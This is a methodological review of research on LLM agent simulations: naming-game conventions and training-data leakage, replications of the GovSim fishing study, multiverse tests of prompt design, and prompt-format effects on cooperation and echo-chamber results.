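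Most published work on the naming game concerns populations, so if a model had drawn on that work, its answer would probably have mentioned a population. The reply therefore weakens the third premise considerably, but does not refute it, because the models answered before playing any rounds. During play, an agent whose "Player 2" keeps changing its choices might begin to infer that it may have several partners, as some people did in laboratory versions of the game.

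### Why repeating a success is not enough

Suppose the second premise is true and every agent knows to repeat a success. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that if agents kept using their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

Even if the agents know a more flexible rule, which is to repeat a letter after a success and copy the partner's letter after a failure, that rule cannot produce consensus either. Llama 3.1 agents that remembered one interaction followed it almost perfectly. When an agent playing M meets one playing Q, each adopts the other's letter, which leaves one M and one Q as before. When two agents match, neither changes. The number of agents on each letter therefore never changes, with ten letters as well as with two.

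The agents' small departures from the rule do not explain why all 40 groups in the experiment settled on M, because those departures favoured Q. After one mismatch, Llama 3.1 agents that had played Q switched to M 95.1 per cent of the time, and agents that had played M switched to Q 99.5 per cent of the time. The pair would therefore both choose Q next in 4.9 per cent of cases and both choose M in 0.5 per cent. If agents remembered only one interaction, the group would slowly drift towards Q.

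Longer memories made agents more likely to abandon Q than M. An agent that had matched on Q and then met M abandoned Q 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for an agent that had matched on M and then met Q. A model could not have learned this asymmetry from the literature on coordination games.

Groups can reach consensus if agents choose what their recent partners mostly chose, as they largely did in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. A model could have learned to adapt to its partners from almost any text about people getting along, even if its training data included no papers on the naming game. The habit would then come from training, but the consensus would still depend on many agents applying it to one another.

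There is also some evidence that models do not necessarily act on what is in their training data. Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had been trained on text but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. When it chose between two random strings, it repeated one after a success 68.9 per cent of the time and the other only 46.6 per cent. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is imperfect because that model chose between letters, but having the literature in its training data was evidently not enough to make the model follow the textbook strategy of consistently repeating a successful choice.

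In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran five classic experiments with twelve small open models and separately asked the models whether they recognised each one. Recognition predicted none of the behaviour he measured. The rebuilt naming game of Downes and colleagues also suggests that recognition doesn't explain behaviour. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an outside adviser, the game was just as recognisable, but groups converged by about round 5 instead of round 16, and always on M.

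### Knowing that a group will agree and knowing on what

A model can learn from the literature that a group will agree, but not that it will agree on M, because the letters are interchangeable in the standard theory. Collective bias is therefore the strongest part of the reply to the objection that models already know the result. The direction of the bias also varies between models, which would be strange if they were all reproducing the same published result.

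A result that nobody had published cannot have leaked into the model's training data. The bias surely still comes from training in some sense, perhaps from how often certain words appear together, since everything a model does depends on its training. But the claim that training gave the model tendencies that led to the result is much weaker than the claim that the training data contained the result.

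Flint and colleagues' work on group size, first posted in October 2025, makes this distinction clearer. Their simulated agents draw their choices from a stored table of probabilities, so they cannot plan for the group or work towards an ending they remember. Any knowledge of the literature can affect the outcome only through the table, which is the same for every group size. The outcome still changes with group size. Single Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay".

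Some large Llama groups never reach consensus at all. To explain this, the team wrote an equation for the share xₖ of agents that have a particular memory k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term removes agents whose memory changes when they interact. The second adds the agents that arrive at memory k, where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Complete agreement on either word is a solution in which nothing changes. But for "less" and "more", both solutions are unstable, so a few deviating agents can move a large Llama group away from agreement. If prior knowledge that coordination games converge explained the agents' convergence, they should have converged for these words too. This is probably the best evidence against the third premise as an explanation of the agents' behavior.

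The network connecting the agents also affects the result, although the agents know nothing about it. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, more competing letters survived in centralised networks than in decentralised ones. A longer memory slowed agents down in decentralised networks, but in centralised ones it made them settle sooner into a divided state. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which extracts choice probabilities the same way as Flint and colleagues, also finds that the network affects consensus.

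Other parts of the reply are weaker. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that committed minorities could not overturn a convention if the agents were following a script towards a predetermined letter. That argument rules out a rigid script, but an agent that knows it should match its partners would also switch once enough of them chose a different letter.

They also cite the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q without any committed agents, and call this a spontaneous loss of consensus. But the experimenters had created that consensus by filling every agent's memory with successful rounds of Q, so the result does not show a group giving up a convention it had formed on its own. It does count against the second premise, because the agents did not strictly repeat what had worked.

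Recall of published results does not explain which word wins, why the winner can depend on the size of the group, or why some groups stay divided. Agreement among 24 agents on a letter is much weaker evidence of anything new, because a familiar habit of adapting to partners would be enough to produce it. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

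Prior knowledge would not make the convention any less real, either. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that people are also subject to a kind of leakage. Economics students, for example, are more likely to play games the way theory predicts. The sociologist Anthony Giddens thought this was a basic condition of social science, because the people it studies take up its concepts and act on them.

### The pruning rule

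Barrie and Törnberg also object to the simulation's code. In the standard mathematical naming game, each agent keeps an inventory of words, and after a match both agents delete every word except the one that matched. They cite a line in the code that carries out this *pruning*, and argue that it makes the agents' later choice of the same word trivial.

In the published description of the experiment, however, the prompt lists every available letter at each interaction, so an agent that has just succeeded can choose a different one. The description mentions pruning only for the mathematical model used as a comparison. The reply defends pruning as an integral part of the naming game without saying whether it applied only to that model, so the exchange leaves unclear whether the rule ever restricted the language-model agents. Logging the options an agent receives after a success would show whether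 it did.

Later experiments show that LLM agents can agree without pruning. In Flint and colleagues' work, an agent's memory loses only its oldest entry, and both words always remain available. Pruning also treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why one word wins more often.

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (August 2026), De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues present a theory that helps to show what pruning does contribute. They deliberately keep the rule and give the model only one decision. A speaker proposes a word from its inventory, and the listener's model answers yes or no. If it answers yes, the program deletes all other words from both inventories. If it answers no, the program adds the word to the listener's inventory, unless it is already there.

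Two rates describe the listener. It accepts words already in its inventory with probability π and new words with probability φ. For a game with two words, let u be the share of agents that have only word A minus the share that have only word B, and let z be the share that have both. In a very large group, u changes at the rate

du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u

A small lead for either word therefore grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. In the standard game π is 1 and φ is 0, so this expression equals 2 and the lead grows quickly. A listener that says yes at random accepts old and new words equally often, so φ equals π and the expression becomes π − 1, which is never positive.

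Pruning drives a large group to consensus only if listeners treat familiar words differently from new ones. A line of ordinary code can make that distinction perfectly, so Barrie and Törnberg would be right that consensus under a pruning rule is weak evidence about language models in particular.

De Nobili and colleagues measured the two rates in groups of up to 150 agents, using three small models. Mistral 7B was close to the standard game at every temperature. Phi-3 14B accepted familiar words about 75 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and about 30 per cent at 2.0. The bracket is slightly negative at 2.0, but those groups still reached consensus, perhaps because the theory is exact only for infinitely large groups. They also state that consensus occurred at every temperature, which seems to conflict with their report that Phi-3 agents at 0.05 still had more than 30 words each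 when the simulation ended.

The prompt in this experiment mentions no game, points or partner, so a model would have little to recognise. However, it asks the listener "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w. A listener that takes the question literally should answer no for a word already on the list and yes for a new one, the reverse of what the theory requires. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could shift the rates but did not test any, so the measured values may reflect the wording of this question as much as the models.

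### Changing the payoffs

Recall is easiest to detect when the rules are changed so that the well-known answer is no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting gave the responder 40 points, which made the responder better off rejecting any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models moved its rejection threshold to the right place. Qwen3-32B, which had no threshold in the normal game, began to reject offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. It apparently reproduced the human threshold instead of working out the right one for the new rules.

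Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose the naming game partly to avoid this problem, because it has no famous answer to reproduce. Bin Tareaf tested a version that rewards agents for failing to match. He reports that this did not reverse the formation of conventions, and treats that as evidence that the finding is robust. If he means that groups still converged when matching lost them points, the result suggests the finding is not robust, because the agents would have been ignoring the rewards and following a script or a shared preference for one name.

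His ordinary naming game shows how easily a researcher can mistake an effect of list order for recall. With five of the models, all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. He initially concluded that the agents were recalling a convention rather than forming one. But all the agents had seen the ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same five models still settled on the same name, but they took 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention. With the shared order, they had needed at most 50, the earliest point at which the program could detect one.

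The shuffled version also replaced unreadable answers with a random name instead of the first name on the list, so list order may not explain the whole delay. Still, the agents seem to have shared a bias toward a particular name. Such a bias differs from both negotiating a name from scratch and knowing a published result. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list from the start in their game.

### Disguised and invented games

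Researchers can also change how a game looks while keeping its structure. Ashery and colleagues made only slight changes of this kind, using random strings and reworded prompts. Barrie and Törnberg object that new labels are unlikely to prevent a model from recognizing a coordination game, and the payoffs do still show that it is one.

Disguising a game more heavily can make models less likely to recognise it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game of choosing numbers from a square in which every line adds up to 15. Models often recognised the original from the rules alone. Recognition fell sharply when the researchers altered the numbers further or turned the game into a story, but the quality of play hardly changed, which suggests that recalled strategies had not been shaping it. The same design would suit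 the naming game if researchers measured recognition and behaviour separately.

Barrie and Törnberg would prefer a completely new game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve the solutions of textbook games but have to compute those of unfamiliar ones, where they should make characteristic errors. This prediction is harder to apply to conventions, which have no single correct solution. A new game may also be more difficult, so a group's failure to agree would not show that its success in the familiar game came from memory. Simple rule-following agents should play the new game too, to establish that consensus is possible.

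Testing a series of increasingly unfamiliar games may be more informative than testing a single invented one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares play across positions that range from well known to new. In studies of conventions, researchers could change the rules step by step, such as by having agents meet in threes or learn their scores late, and see whether behaviour changes abruptly as the game becomes less familiar. Although an invented game would not remove a general habit of adapting to partners, it would remove any memory of how that particular game ends.

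### Looking at the training data and inside the model

Researchers can search the entire training text of a few open models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses such models to check whether they reproduce passages from that text, and distinguishes what a model can reproduce from what it tends to reproduce under ordinary prompts. That distinction is central to the dispute, but the method is hard to apply to the naming game, where an agent produces a single letter and every letter occurs in the training data. A search could show whether the training text describes the naming game, but not whether those descriptions influenced the agent's choice. To test that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the relevant papers, and compare the groups they form.

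An easier check is to search the agents' written reasoning. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, searched 1,800 of the model o3's explanations for words such as "laboratory" and the names of researchers who had run the original experiments. "Laboratory" appeared 311 times, so o3 apparently treated the market as a possible experiment, although the word appeared mostly in reasoning about how to earn more. Finding no such words would prove little, since a model can use knowledge without mentioning it. In the original naming game, the limit of six tokens per answer left almost no reasoning to search.

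Barrie and Törnberg mention two further methods. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a very low value suggests that the text was in its training data. This method would probably miss the kind of leakage at issue, because a newly written prompt can describe a familiar game. *Sparse autoencoders* separate a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. If one feature became active whenever the model processed text about coordination games, researchers could check whether it was also active during play.

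That would still only show that the model recognises the game. To test whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether the agents' choices changed. They would also have to suppress unrelated features as a control, because any interference might disrupt the model's play. This is feasible for a two-word naming game with an open model. The researchers would extract the 1,365 choice probabilities with the feature active and again with it suppressed, then simulate groups from both tables. If the groups agreed equally often and on the same words, then the model's recognition of the game, at least as far as that feature captures it, did not produce the convention.

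## Rebuilding a simulation from its published description

Other researchers need a working copy of the simulation to test whether a pattern came from a leading prompt, the model's prior knowledge or interaction among the agents. They can run the original team's code or write their own from the published description. If they get a different result, its meaning depends on what they changed.

### Kinds of replication

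Researchers use the words "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently, so it is clearer to describe what the second team kept.

| Kind | What the second team keeps | What agreement supports | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The code, the prompts and, if possible, the model | The code really produces the published result | Broken software, a changed model or a lucky first result |
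| Reimplementation | The published description | The description contains what matters | A missing or overlooked detail, or a mistake in either version |
| New design | The claim | The claim holds beyond one set-up | A limit to the claim, or a poor test of it |

Yang's test of the consensus that Chuang and colleagues had reported is an example of a new design.

Reruns change the least, but they can still fail. *The reliability of replications* (2025) had 85 independent teams try to reproduce the numbers in one study of policy preferences and immigration, to measure how much researchers vary on a task where little variation is expected. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents recovered most of the results, and the failures came partly from the agents' errors and partly from necessary details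 missing from the papers. *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation* (Huang and Cetinkaya, 2026) finds that the reproducibility of computer simulations in general remains limited despite recent improvements.

A successful rerun also repeats any leading prompt or programming error in the original. A rerun is more informative if the second team adds a comparison the first team lacked. Garcia et al. (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, reran a test of negotiation among LLM agents and found that in many scenarios a single agent could do about as well as a group. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that communication among the agents helped.

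### Rerunning "Cooperate or Collapse"

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that can grow back. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses. A group passes if it is still fishing after 12 months. With a full lake, each agent can safely take ten tons a month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100.

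All but the most powerful models failed, and the best one had a survival rate below 54 per cent. The original experiments also included a *universalisation* prompt, based on the question "What if everybody does this?", which helped several weaker models survive.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishing version with eight of the original models, three times each. They used the original code after updating old dependencies and repairing broken set-up files. They had only about 70 hours of computing time, so they left out several large open models, and they left out the Claude models because access was expensive. They then added four newer models and a version of the game about household rubbish. The table gives the average number of months each group survived, out of 12.

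| Model | In the original study | Fishing | Fishing with universalisation | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 1 | 12 | Not tested |
| Llama-3-70B | Yes | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Yes | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 12 | 12 | 12 |
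| GPT-4o-mini | No | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

With the ordinary fishing prompt, all eight original models passed or failed as they had before. The universalisation prompt again helped the weaker models, except the two Llama 2 models. Three runs are enough to detect differences this large, but not to estimate a survival rate precisely. Curvo and colleagues did not rerun the other two original scenarios, about a pasture and industrial pollution. Their results therefore do not test the 54 per cent figure, which apparently averages over all three scenarios.

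The rerun is also evidence on whether the cooperation was emergent. GPT-4-turbo agents each caught 120 tons in total and never exceeded the sustainable limit. This is possible only if every agent takes exactly ten tons every month, including the first, before any of them has said anything. Discussion therefore cannot have produced this amount, though it may have helped the agents keep to it. The agents probably each worked out the same fair share, and running them in isolation would test this. By contrast, four of the original models usually emptied the lake in the first month, so their agents had no chance to agree on a limit.

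The original effect of universalisation is real, but two further reproductions suggest that much of it may come from giving agents the answer to a calculation. Besides raising a moral question, the prompt tells agents that stocks will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and the program fills in that amount. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

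The claim that only the largest models succeed also needs qualifying for newer models. DeepSeek-V3, which is very large, nearly matched GPT-4-turbo, but van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

#### Rubbish instead of fish

In the rubbish version, agents share a house and have to remove rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishing version. Of the 11 models tested on both, eight survived every run with rubbish and three survived every run with fish. Agents also discussed taking turns removing rubbish, which they never did with fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may be averse to losses, or may have learned from their training data that people share chores.

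A simpler possible explanation is that the model tends to name large numbers, which would empty the lake but might keep the house clean. Testing simple programmed agents that always name the same number could show how much of the difference this tendency explains. Whatever the cause, a model's failure at the lake does not show that it is generally unable to manage a shared resource.

#### Mixed groups

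Success at the lake can also be fragile. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake collapsed after 3.7 months on average. It would last about that long if the newcomer took 20 tons in the first month and the agents otherwise took ten tons each per month. The stock doubles after each month's fishing, so a first catch of 60 tons would leave 40, which would grow to 80. Catches of 50 tons in each of the next two months would reduce the stock to 60 and then 20 after regrowth, and the agents would empty the lake in the fourth month. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all 12 months because the DeepSeek agents reduced their catches when stocks were low.

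In three runs with two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, the lake survived once and collapsed twice, after three and four months. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weaker ones, since the GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches after talking to the DeepSeek agents. That seems right, although this influence did not always prevent a collapse.

Curvo and colleagues also translated the prompts into Japanese to see whether a language associated with a more collectivist culture would encourage cooperation. They found no significant differences, but there were large changes in catch that a pass mark based on survival doesn't measure. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, but its average catch fell from 119 to 86 tons. GPT-4o's catch rose from 71 to 87 tons, but its lake lasted only 11 months, which is a failure by the original standard. They report no measure of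 variation between runs for the Japanese results, so these changes may be due to chance.

The reproduction also reports its number of runs inconsistently. Its methods section gives three runs for the original experiments and five for the new ones, but a table caption mentions a single run and the account of the mixed groups describes three. This matters for the smaller effects, but little for a difference as large as one month versus 12.

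### Eight versions of the naming game

Running the original code shows whether the result recurs, but not whether the published description is complete. To test that, Downes and colleagues wrote their own version of the two-letter naming game. They found six choices that a reader of the main text could easily make differently. The supplement specifies four of them and the main text specifies one, but neither specifies how to treat unreadable answers. They then ran a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats a study under many versions of its design to see whether the result holds. They compared a baseline with seven variants that each changed one choice, using 20 runs per version.

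| Version | Runs that settled on M | Average round of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: memory as a table, newest entry first, outside observer | 7 of 20 | 16.1 |
| Memory as sentences | 9 of 20 | 15.6 |
| Memory as JSON, a format for structured data | 6 of 20 | 17.6 |
| Oldest memory first | 9 of 20 | 19.9 |
| Score counted over the whole game, not just the remembered rounds | 7 of 20 | 14.9 |
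| Every agent paired once per round, instead of random pairs | 11 of 20 | 19.4 |
| Random letter after an unreadable answer, without asking again | 7 of 20 | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as a player | 20 of 20 | 5.3 |

The first seven versions settled on M in 30 to 55 per cent of runs, a spread that chance can easily explain. In the last version, which addressed the model as a player, every run settled on M, and the groups agreed about three times as fast. The original description states that the model is an outside observer, so the last version is not a defensible reading of it. But it shows what could happen if somebody missed that statement, which would be easy to do because most people would naturally write "you are playing a game".

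The comparison changed the task as well as the form of address. The baseline asks the model to predict which letter Player 1 *will* choose, while the other version asks it to choose a letter itself. A good forecast has to allow for Player 1's mistakes, but a model choosing for itself can simply pick the best move. The original prompt instead asks for advice on which letter Player 1 *should* pick. The baseline probably follows the original main text, which describes the observer as forecasting. None of the eight versions asks for advice, so it is unclear whether the person addressed or the switch from forecasting to deciding caused the effect.

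#### Single agents and groups

Downes and colleagues also tested single agents with seven memories, collecting 300 answers per memory and version. With an empty memory, baseline agents chose M 68 per cent of the time. The four models in the original study had no such preference, so the rebuilt game cannot show a bias that appears only in groups. But the baseline groups settled on Q in 13 of 20 runs. They attribute this reversal to chance, because the results for each of the seven observer versions are compatible with an even split.

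Across all seven versions, groups settled on M in 56 of 140 runs (40 per cent), which makes chance a less convincing explanation. If the versions share the same underlying rate, the 95 per cent interval is 32 to 48 per cent, which excludes an even split. This is only suggestive, because the rates may differ between versions and all seven reused the same 20 seeds. But groups may really have leaned towards Q even though their members' first choices favoured M. Flint and colleagues found reversals of this kind in their own simulations.

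The player version is also hard to explain from the answers of single agents. With an empty memory, these agents chose M only 59 per cent of the time, less often than in the baseline. With the mixed memories that had revealed the original bias towards M, they favoured Q. Yet all 20 groups settled on M. Seven memories are evidently too few to predict what a group will do. Extracting the choice probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories, as Flint and colleagues did, would be a better way to connect individual answers to group outcomes.

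The single-agent test asks one agent a direct question, so how agents are paired and how unreadable answers are treated cannot affect the result. Any differences in the versions that changed those two things are therefore noise. Changing the format or order of the memories produced differences larger than this noise. Format and order therefore affected individual answers, even though 20 runs were too few to detect an effect on groups.

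#### What the experiment can support

Downes and colleagues draw cautious conclusions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the original study did not, set the temperature to 0.7 instead of 0.5, and let the model reason at length, while the original limited each answer to six tokens. Their results therefore show how sensitive the new version is, not whether the original finding was right. They changed one choice at a time, so they could not detect choices that matter only in combination. Testing every combination of six two-way choices would take 64 versions. A single case also cannot show how often an overlooked detail determines a result.

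The original left only one choice completely open, which was how to handle unreadable answers. This choice made little difference because only 127 of about 32,000 answers were unreadable.

### What 28 papers leave open

To see how common such gaps are, Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026. For each item on a checklist, they asked whether another programmer could set it correctly from the paper and its linked materials without guessing. An item scored 2 if the materials settled it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all. For example, mentioning "a memory module" without explaining what goes into it scores 1.

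The review found 705 open choices, an average of about 25 per paper. None of the 28 papers fully specified the main call to the model, the step that produces the agents' behaviour. On the items about building prompts and processing answers, 77 per cent of scores (236 of 306) were below 2. These include scores for items that were partly described, so 77 per cent is not the share of information that was missing.

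The gaps were mostly in what happens after the model answers. For descriptions of how prompts were built, 62 per cent of scores were below 2, compared with 96 per cent for descriptions of how answers were turned into actions. In 85 per cent of papers, it was unclear whether the program would ask the model again after an unreadable answer, and 93 per cent did not report how often such answers occurred. By contrast, papers described their agents' general architecture fairly well.

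Papers that made policy recommendations scored an average of 0.72 out of 2 on the main call, compared with 1.00 for papers about how a mechanism works. Weaker documentation in policy papers would be worrying because their claims have the greatest practical consequences. However, these papers also tended to have more complicated simulations, and Downes and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

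One person scored every paper. Another scorer might draw the line between "partly" and "fully" differently, which could change the 77 per cent figure considerably. The finding that almost nobody reports the rate of unreadable answers is more reliable because it requires less judgement.

Downes and colleagues chose the naming game because they considered it well documented, so any gaps would give a conservative estimate of the problem. Their scores only partly support that judgment. The naming-game paper has fewer open choices than average (21), but it scores 0.64 on its main call, below the average of 0.90.

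Not all of the 705 open choices threaten the results. Most of those tested in the naming game made no detectable difference to the groups, but researchers cannot tell in advance which ones will matter. The team proposes a documentation template, ODD+LLM, with a fixed place to record each choice.

### One persona in three formats

A complete description has to include details that many researchers would consider cosmetic. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues reported on pairs of agents playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earned three points if both cooperated and one if both defected. If only one defected, it earned five and its partner earned nothing. Every agent's persona told it to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns it could exploit. The persona came as a short paragraph, a list of bullet points or a table.

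Cooperation was lower with bullet points than with a paragraph, by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller study from October by the same researchers, reports very similar figures and adds other comparisons.

| Model | Change from paragraph to bullet points | Change from paragraph to table | Change from bullet points to table |
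|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The paragraph and the bullet points differ slightly in wording as well as format. The paragraph includes "while staying competitive" in its instruction to adjust strategy, but the list has a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive". The bullet points and the table share almost all their wording, so the last column gives the best estimate of the effect of format alone. That effect is very large for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Gemini behaved the same with bullet points and the table, so its 36-point drop could come from the wording.

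Unreadable answers could also contribute, because the program recorded an answer as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. A format that led to more unreadable answers would therefore make the agents look less cooperative. Ye and colleagues logged whether each answer was valid, so comparing failure rates across formats would show whether this happened.

Changing the format of the agents' memory mattered much less. Ye and colleagues showed the history as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by at most 6.2 points. Gemini's changed by up to 13.8 points, but its runs varied so much that the difference was not significant.

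Describing the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over a standard description of the game. Since cooperation cannot exceed 100 per cent, it was at most 80.7 per cent with the standard description. In the experiment on formats, agents with the same paragraph persona cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time. The study doesn't discuss this gap of at least 17 points. The two experiments describe the same game in different words, and the gap may arise because only the standard description includes the goal of maximising total points.

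#### Does interaction amplify the effect?

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one copied its opponent's previous move. Replacing the paragraph with bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points when two agents played each other. They call this larger effect between agents amplification, and found it in Claude and Gemini too. In DeepSeek, the effect shrank from ten points against the programs to one point between agents.

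Replacing the paragraph with a table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points against the programs but by only one point between agents. This is the opposite of the amplification we might expect, given that one defection can provoke another. A researcher who tested only pairs of agents would have concluded that the table made no difference. Against the program that always cooperated, agents with the table earned two points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest difference possible, so the agents with the table must have always defected and those with the paragraph must never have defected.

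The prompts also differed between the two settings. Agents playing a program were told that their opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while agents playing each other were told that the other player was a model with the same prompt framing. This information alone might lead an agent to exploit the program but cooperate with an apparent copy of itself. The results therefore mix the effect of interaction with the effect of this information. Comparing first-round choices would help separate the two, since the players have not yet interacted.

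If agents' cooperation depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points, that undermines a claim about human cooperation based on the simulation. An operator would still want to know that reformatting a prompt could turn a cooperative pair of agents hostile. For either purpose, a general claim that "LLM agents cooperate" fails unless it states the prompt and the model.

### Echo chambers and the structure of the network

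Ye and colleagues' other simulation put 100 agents on a social network for 15 rounds to discuss AI regulation. Each agent saw posts only from its neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The agents' opinions were fixed, so the experiment measured who interacted with whom and could not show anyone becoming more extreme.

The main measure, *stance assortativity*, compares the share of reposts and replies between agents in the same opinion group, o, with the share expected if opinion made no difference, e:

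r = (o − e) / (1 − e)

The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation. In the May study, Ye and colleagues compared three networks that had the same number of connections per agent but differed in *homophily*, which is how often neighbours shared an opinion at the start.

| Starting homophily | Final assortativity | Interactions within the same group |
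|---|---|---|
| Low (0.02 to 0.10) | 0.142 | 46.2% |
| Medium (0.12 to 0.20) | 0.247 | 54.2% |
| High (0.22 to 0.30) | 0.287 | 53.8% |

It is reasonable for the simulation's result to depend on homophily. Theories of echo chambers hold that people end up in them partly because they are connected to like-minded people, and real networks differ in how strongly this is so. A simulation that gave the same result for every network would be harder to believe. The dependence limits the claim to certain networks but does not invalidate it. However, the conclusion should still hold after a change that has no counterpart in the society under study, such as writing personas in bullet points.

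Ye and colleagues set the threshold for an echo chamber at 50 per cent of interactions within the same group. That threshold suits two groups of equal size, but these agents fall into three groups (against, neutral and in favour). Even the network with low homophily had positive assortativity, so its agents interacted within their own group more often than chance would predict. Homophily may have strengthened the echo chamber rather than created it.

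The team also varied which agents had the most connections. The share of interactions within groups ranged from 69 per cent when these agents opposed regulation to 76 per cent when they supported it. Assortativity did not change significantly. All these networks had medium homophily, yet the shares were far above the 54 per cent in the table, so something besides homophily and the opinions of well-connected agents must have affected the result.

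Before seeing the results, researchers should decide which changes ought to matter. This depends on the claim and is not always easy to decide. Ye and colleagues, for example, treat the number of posts in an agent's feed as an implementation detail, although they also describe exposure to posts as central to models of echo chambers. Platforms choose how much to show their users, so an effect of feed size could be a real finding about platforms.

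The October study changed the persona format in this simulation too. When prose replaced bullet points, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time but chose the same agent to repost or reply to only 55.1 per cent of the time. Assortativity fell by 0.194, more than the difference between the networks with low and high homophily. The bullet points gave each agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose gave it in words, so the change again went beyond format. The 55.1 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs with the *same* format would agree. Small random differences in early posts would change what agents see later, and the measure counts agents that chose nobody in either run as disagreeing.

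Prose made GPT-5.2 and Gemini agents interact more across groups, but it reduced cross-group interaction among DeepSeek agents by 7.4 percentage points.

The results for GPT-5.2 also differ between the May and October studies. In May, increasing the feed from five to ten posts raised assortativity by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the larger feed raised it by only 0.001, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.021, while more frequent activity raised it by 0.068. The studies' different statistical tests cannot explain why the estimated effect of feed size changed. Both studies used the same model name, the same number of agents and rounds, and the same settings for feed size and activity. The cause may be chance, a change in the networks or code, or a different way of grouping opinions. The provider may also have changed the model behind the name,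 which rerunning the original code could not undo.

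## Closed models that change or disappear

The name "GPT-5.2" in a paper does not identify exactly what answered the prompts. GPT-5.2 is a *closed* model, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers' programs send prompts to the provider's servers through an interface called an API, and the provider controls everything on the other side of it.

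### What a model name leaves open

A *model snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a model. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company replaced the model behind the alias "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026. Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to a new model in January and again in May.

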